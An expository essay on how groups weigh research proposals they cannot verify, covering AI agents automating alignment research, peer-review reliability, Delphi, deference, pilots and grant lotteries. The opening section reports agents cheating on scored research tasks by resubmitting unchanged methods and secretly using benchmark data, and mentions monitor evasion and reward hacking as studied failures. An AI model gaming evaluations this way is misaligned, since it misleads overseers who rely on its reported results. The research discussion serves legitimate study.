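Each agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper explaining it, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results. The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

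The share of the gap closed by the best method ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how people measure success. In all ten cases, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had all written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

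Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had some random error in their scores, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The unseen benchmarks make it unlikely that luck explains the whole result, but they don't correct for the agents' advantage over the humans.

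The human ideas also test experts' predictions on a small scale. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. The scoring was strict, since a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero overall. Even so, an experienced researcher's belief that her idea was worth trying was fairly weak evidence that it would work on the first attempt.

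In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. An agent that gets scores every half hour soon learns if it started in a poor direction, so it gains little from expert guidance. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much guidance would help a researcher who must choose a direction years before she gets any result.

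Models have done well on other research tasks with clear scores. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model planned experiments while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the score of the best expert attempts with less than half the computing, although the uncertainty was large.

Agents can cheat even when their work is scored. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score through random variation, and some secretly used benchmark data.

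### When researchers have only each other's judgment

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examined what happens without a score. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal was to measure whether a model can get past a monitoring system more easily after noticing side effects such as delays.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5. For each set, four of them rated the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues could therefore compare each researcher's preferences with those of two people who hadn't taken part in her discussion. The table shows how often they preferred the same proposal, grouped by the first researcher's confidence.

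| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise to 68%, but that figure covers only strongly confident researchers after discussion. Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among confident researchers it rose from 59% to 68%, but this could be due to chance, because each figure comes from fewer than 80 comparisons.

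In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements came from somebody misreading the proposal, and 9% from somebody not knowing about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix such mistakes. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. A conversation can clarify these differences without giving either person a reason to change her mind.

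To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that other researchers would agree with this preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model agreed about 41% of the time. Because there are so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

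Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall figure of 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Both the human raters and the models had instructions not to focus on how directly a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance on this test.

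The humans may not have shown their best judgment either. A reader who commented on *TASTE* calculated that they had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The paper's schedule gives the same figure, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for each group of 15 proposals. Researchers who spent a day on each proposal might agree more often. In practice, though, researchers often judge a colleague's idea in less than ten minutes.

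### Why agreement isn't accuracy

*TASTE* describes the 77% figure as the accuracy of expert researchers, but it measures only how often they agree. To work out how often they are right, one has to assume something about their mistakes. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability *p* and make independent mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

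Solving this for the agreement rates in the study gives the following results.

| Agreement | Accuracy if mistakes are independent | Likelihood ratio of one researcher's preference |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (all ratings before discussion) | 62% | 1.6 |
| 68% (strong confidence after discussion) | 80% | 4 |
| 77% (pairs in the final test) | 87% | 6.5 |

On this assumption, a colleague's quick preference between two random proposals deserves a little weight, and her confident judgment that one proposal is far better deserves quite a lot.

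But the researchers' mistakes may be correlated. Suppose one proposal in each pair sounds more impressive, and every researcher picks it 87% of the time whether or not it is better. Any two researchers will still agree 77% of the time. If the impressive proposal is better only half the time, the researchers are right half the time, and their preferences are no evidence of which proposal is better. The researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they could well share some tastes.

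A model's score has the same ambiguity. If the chosen researcher's preferences were right 70% of the time, a model that always picked the better proposal would score 70%, below the humans' 77%. A model that copied the humans' shared mistakes would score higher. This ambiguity probably doesn't explain the low scores so far, because some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the proposals, which is bad judgment whichever proposal is better. But it could become a serious problem later if developers train models to match these preferences and then treat a high score as proof of good judgment.

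Researchers could test some of the preferences by carrying out both proposals in a pair. They would learn which experiment worked and perhaps which result others found useful, but they would still have to judge which mattered more for the safety of future systems.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) describe how shared mistakes could mislead the people who decide whether an advanced AI is safe. Those people would combine many pieces of research, which may share assumptions and methods. The AI agents doing the research may also share the same training, and the humans checking it may share biases. In a post on the same argument, the researchers explain that the overall assessment can then be wrong even if each piece of evidence is sound and no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

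Suppose five tests each catch a dangerous system 80% of the time. If they fail independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared assumption makes all of them useless, they will all miss it about once in 20 cases.

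## How a group can weigh proposals it cannot verify

A field has to choose between proposals even when nobody can check them. Funders decide which applications to pay for, and laboratories decide what their students will work on. Most groups ask several experts and combine their opinions, which helps only if the experts can tell good proposals from bad ones.

### How consistently experts judge the same work

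The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has tested its reviewers twice by sending the same papers to two separate committees. In 2014, the organisers picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that both finished reviewing.

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the two committees disagreed on 23% of them. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so if both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The committees did better than chance, but when one accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

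The committees agreed least about the top papers. One set of committees chose 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other set chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The organisers later showed committee chairs what the other committee had written about papers they had disagreed on. In 48% of responses, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Few of them seem to have given the other committee's view the equal weight that Elga recommends.

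Unlike conference reviewers, grant reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) examined how 43 reviewers rated 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It found no agreement among the reviewers about which applications were better.

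But *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) points out that the NIH had funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were comparing strong applications with each other. Across the full range of applications at the NIH and another organisation, it found a reliability above 0.6, meaning that more than 60% of the variation in scores came from differences between applications. Reviewers can therefore separate weak applications from strong ones, but have much more trouble ranking the strong ones.

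Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they looked up citations seven years later. Reviewers' scores had a clear relationship with citation counts among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Part of this difference may be statistical, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes any relationship harder to see.

Asking more reviewers helps, but a group may need a lot of them. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has

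reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The funder at 0.29 would need eight reviews per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, and the funder at 0.18 would need 14. The funders used about three to five.

Better reviewers may not solve the problem either. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much they disagreed, so a funder would gain little by retraining the harsh ones. Reviews by specialists in an application's subject showed about 15% more disagreement than average, perhaps because specialists notice more to dispute.

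Reviewers could agree perfectly and still be wrong. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both chose the papers with the most references would always agree.

### Collecting verdicts before discussion

In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for questions that experts could answer only by judgment. It usually works like this:

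1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons.
2. A coordinator summarises the answers and reasons without naming anyone.
3. The experts read the summary and revise their answers if they want to.
4. The group repeats the last two steps until the answers stop changing much.

In an early trial of the Delphi method, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the last round, they ranged from 167 to 360. This shows that the method can bring experts' estimates closer together, but not that it leads them to the right answer, which is still unknown.

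The first round is the most valuable for a group worried about copying, because nobody has heard a senior colleague's opinion yet and each answer is close to an independent judgment. In later rounds, some experts will change their answers because of a good reason in the summary, and others because their answers were far from the middle. The final figures don't show who changed for which reason, so a group should report the first answers alongside the last ones.

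Ordinary panel discussions have the same problem. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so one panel's consensus didn't help predict another's. If discussion had mainly helped reviewers see which applications were better, agreement between panels should have risen too.

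*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a study in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no more closely than the averages of their members' earlier scores. Discussion can still correct plain mistakes, such as the misread proposals in the *TASTE* study, so there is a case for discussing proposals after everyone has written down a verdict.

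Delphi doesn't remove errors that all the experts shared from the start. Anonymity also has a drawback, because it hides expertise along with fame. An expert on detector noise may want her noise estimate to count for more than a theorist's, but readers of a summary without names can't see her expertise unless she explains her reasons well.

### Saying whose opinion it is

A written verdict can still repeat someone else's opinion. *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends that people say when they are deferring and to whom. If they have adjusted a probability after hearing others, they should also give their earlier figure.

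Listeners should count an opinion only once, however many people repeat it. Suppose a listener gives a proposal a 10% chance and hears five committee members recommend it, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If all five are independent, she should move to 99%. If three of them are repeating what a fourth told them, she has heard only two independent opinions and should move only to 64%.

People have reasons to keep quiet about deferring. Admitting that an opinion is borrowed makes them sound less clever, and in some communities anyone who states a view has to defend it in debate or give it up. *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests that people who defer answer a challenge by referring the critic to the person they trust, and that others treat this as a respectable reply. They can also say what would make them stop trusting that person, such as a visible error in an important argument. A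 critic can then question their choice of whom to trust, even when the two can't debate the subject itself, such as genetics.

The bigger difficulty is that people often don't know they are deferring. One warning sign is that a claim seems like something everyone knows, but the person can't recall any argument for it or say what would change her mind. This test misses many cases, because people who adopt a colleague's conclusion have often learned his arguments too. Naming the source of an opinion can also backfire, because some listeners will take the opinion more seriously if its source is famous.

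A group can sometimes act without resolving the disputed claim. *Tools for deferring gracefully* advises people to look for a weaker claim that they can judge for themselves and that is enough to decide what to do. For example, a physicist in 1973 who couldn't say whether interferometers would ever detect gravitational waves might still have been able to judge whether a cheap study of the noise was worth funding.

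### Testing a proposal without believing it

Deferring to peers about what deserves investigation is safer than deferring to them about what is true, because an investigation can show that the deference was a mistake. Suppose a proposal has a 30% chance of working, costs 10 to pursue and returns 30 if it works. Pursuing it returns 9 on average, which is 1 less than it costs, so a group that can only pursue it or drop it should drop it.

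Now suppose the group can first run a pilot that costs 1. A proposal that would work has an 80% chance of passing the pilot, and one that wouldn't has a 20% chance. The group goes ahead only if the proposal passes.

- The proposal is good and passes 24% of the time, which gains 20.
- It is bad and passes 14% of the time, which loses 10.
- Otherwise the group stops and loses nothing beyond the cost of the pilot.

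The average result is 0.24 × 20 − 0.14 × 10 − 1, a gain of 2.4, so the group is right to test the proposal even though it still thinks the proposal will probably fail.

The table shows the average result for proposals with different chances of working. Dropping a proposal always gives 0.

| Chance that the proposal works | Pursue it at once | Run the pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7.0 | −1.2 |
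| 30% | −1.0 | +2.4 |
| 50% | +5.0 | +6.0 |
| 70% | +11.0 | +9.6 |

With these figures, the pilot is the best choice whenever the proposal's chance of working is between about 17% and 58%. Two colleagues who put that chance at 20% and 55% disagree a lot, but they should both vote for the pilot. A peer's recommendation with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move a listener from 10% to 31%, which is enough to justify a pilot but not enough to justify going ahead without one.

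The pilot doesn't have to be very accurate. If it passes 80% of good proposals, it is worth running for a 30% proposal as long as it passes fewer than about 54% of bad ones. But if it passes good and bad proposals equally often, the group learns nothing, drops the proposal anyway and loses the pilot's cost of 1. If the group mistakes this useless pilot for a good one and pursues the proposals that pass, its average loss rises to 1.5 when half of all proposals pass.

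Pilot results can mislead a group in a hard-to-check domain. The group can know that a pilot passes 80% of good proposals only if someone later found out which proposals were good. A small version of a detector can show whether its designers have understood the noise, but a pilot of a method meant for conditions that don't exist yet may pass for reasons that won't hold when those conditions arise.

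Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, show how much people can learn by carrying ideas out. They took 43 research ideas about language models, all previously rated by experts. Other experts had written 19 of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, had written 24. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

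| Average overall score (1 to 10) | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas written by experts | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Ideas written by the model | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The first raters clearly preferred the model's ideas to the experts'. After researchers carried out the projects, the experts' ideas scored higher, although this difference could be due to chance. Asking more raters at the start probably wouldn't have helped, because the raters tended to overrate the same kind of idea. One of the model's proposals excited them because it promised to have native speakers judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer marked the project down for it.

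Within each group, an idea's early score also predicted its later score poorly, with correlations ranging from −0.39 to 0.21 depending on the measure. With so few ideas, these figures are imprecise, and noise in the ratings would hide part of any real relationship. The later scores are also reviewers' opinions, though these reviewers could see results. One early rater wrote that an idea was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on how the experiments turned out.

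### Giving people different jobs

A group can also split up its members to test more than one approach. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a group often does better when some researchers work on an approach other than the one they think is most likely to be right.

Take the earlier example of twenty researchers who all give approach A an 80% chance of being right and approach B a 20% chance. Suppose that exactly one of the approaches is right, and that each person working on it has a 20% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. If *n* people work on A and the rest on B,

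chance that somebody succeeds = 0.8 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.8^(20 − *n*))

If all twenty work on A, the group succeeds 79% of the time. The best split, 13 on A and 7 on B, raises that to 91%. A fourteenth person on A would add very little because 13 others are already trying, whereas the seventh person on B still helps.

Someone has to persuade seven people to work on an approach they think is probably wrong. Kitcher suggested that ambition might persuade them, since a researcher who wants credit has a reason to avoid a crowded approach. Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that science benefits from giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, because this draws researchers towards approaches where their work adds most.

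Credit is a fairly weak incentive in this example. If everyone maximises their own chance of being the first to succeed, 19 people will work on A and one on B, and the group will succeed 83% of the time. If the work were easier, so that each person on the right approach had a 50% chance, three people would move to B and the group would succeed 97.5% of the time. The people on A would then be so likely to get its result that another person would gain less by joining them. A priority rule also works only if people can agree on who made the discovery, and they may not be able to when nobody can check the claim.

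Members of a group can differ in how much they defer to each other, as well as in what they work on. A proposal that circulates among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, ties deference to a person's role. Someone who allocates money needs accurate beliefs, so she should defer freely to people who know more. An explorer looks for what the group has missed, so she has a reason to work where others don't and to avoid sharing all their beliefs. A forecaster supplies opinions for others to rely on, and should report what she concluded for herself.

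This resolves some of the conflict between the advice to defer and the advice to think independently, because the two suit different jobs. It is also a reason not to rely on someone who allocates money, since many of her opinions are second-hand. But the roles are hard to keep separate in practice. A forecaster has to distinguish her own conclusion from what she believes after listening to everyone, as Dellsén's idea of acceptance also requires. An explorer who has spent three years on a neglected approach will probably start to sound like a forecaster who recommends it.

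### Drawing lots

When reviewers can't tell which proposals near the funding line are better, a funder can choose among them by lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes two kinds of partial lottery. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has rejected proposals below a quality threshold and drawn lots among the rest. The British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation do much the same. The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal. It funds those whose whole range is above the funding line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the others.

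Some evidence suggests that little would be lost. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports an analysis which found that NIH scores could pick out the top 2% of grants but had almost no power to predict success between 2% and 20%, where the funding line usually falls. Wang describes how an American stimulus law allowed the NIH's heart institute to fund 165 grants that had missed the line. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that had met it, though this doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good.

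Supporters also say that lotteries save reviewers from arguing over ties and give unusual proposals a better chance. Because only luck separates the winners from the losers, a funder can also find out what effect its grants had by comparing how the two groups do later.

Funders' experience with lotteries is encouraging but limited. Wang reports that applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured the lottery by about two to one, and that scientists in another survey rejected a pure lottery but accepted one held after peer review had screened the proposals. A German study cited in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) found that a lottery held before peer review was associated with more women being selected and a lower estimated cost. These findings concern fairness, cost and popularity, not whether lotteries lead to better research.

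Goldberg and his co-authors prove that if a funder can assign probabilities to how good each proposal is, a lottery never beats choosing the proposal with the highest expected result. A lottery's expected result is an average of the proposals' expected results, and an average can't exceed the highest of them. If one proposal has a 31% chance of working and another has 29%, choosing the first succeeds 31% of the time and tossing a coin succeeds 30%.

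The loss is small when the proposals really are close. Goldberg and colleagues also think that funders often have no probabilities they can trust, and that a lottery then protects them against the worst case. Suppose a funder can fund only one of two proposals and has no idea which is better. Any fixed choice might be wrong, while a coin toss has a 50% chance of picking the better proposal, whichever it is. This is a good argument for a funder who wants that guarantee, but a funder who cares only about average results has no reason to prefer the coin. Goldberg and colleagues also object that drawing at random from all proposals above a threshold can fund a clearly weaker proposal and reject a clearly stronger one.

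A lottery is also an unreliable way to get variety. If 18 of the 20 proposals in a draw use the favoured approach and the funder can afford four, the draw will miss both of the unusual ones 63% of the time. A funder that wants somebody to try the unpopular approach would do better to reserve a place for it.

### What the procedures cost

Most of these procedures take more of experts' time. NeurIPS increased its committees' workload by about 10% to review a tenth of its papers twice. The Norwegian funder that needed 14 reviews per application was using fewer than five, so it would need about three times as many. Carrying out an idea takes far longer than reviewing it. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers spent about 52 minutes on each finished project, while the people who carried out the ideas spent about 103 hours and earned about $2,700 each.

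Investigating a claim independently takes time. *Tools for deferring gracefully* notes that it may not be worth any one person's while, even if the group would gain a lot from one member doing it. Groups may need to pay people for this work or give them credit for it, including when it confirms what everybody already thought.

Dividing people between approaches also means some of them will spend years on the wrong one. In the example with twenty researchers, the seven who work on B are wasting their time four times out of five.

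Support is hardest to justify for ideas that most experts reject, because the experts are usually right. Since 2017 the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a vote, often called a golden ticket, that guarantees funding for one proposal whatever the rest of the panel thinks. The reasoning is that a lone supporter may have seen something that the average score hides.

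Wang tested this reasoning on 10,625 papers that another machine-learning conference, ICLR, had rejected. He imagined the conference accepting 10% more papers and compared the later citation rankings of papers chosen by different rules. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as rejected papers chosen at random. The rejected papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher than those with one enthusiastic reviewer.

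This is fairly strong evidence that a lone high score doesn't mean much, but weaker evidence against golden tickets themselves. A reviewer can give a paper a high score without choosing it over everything else she read, which a single ticket would force her to do. Wang could trace citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and an average can hide a few great successes. Work that many researchers already like also tends to get more citations. Still, anyone who wants to fund a minority's favourites has to explain why those proposals would do better than the runners-up.

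A rare success may be worth a great deal. If a rejected idea has a 3% chance of working and takes 10 units of resources to pursue, it has to return more than 333 units if it works to justify pursuing it without a pilot. If the group first runs the pilot from the earlier example, the idea has to return only about 133. A group can therefore take more unpopular ideas seriously if it has a test that takes few resources and can at least roughly separate good ideas from bad ones. Without such a test, an idea has to meet the higher threshold, and the group has to rely on somebody's unverified claim that it would.
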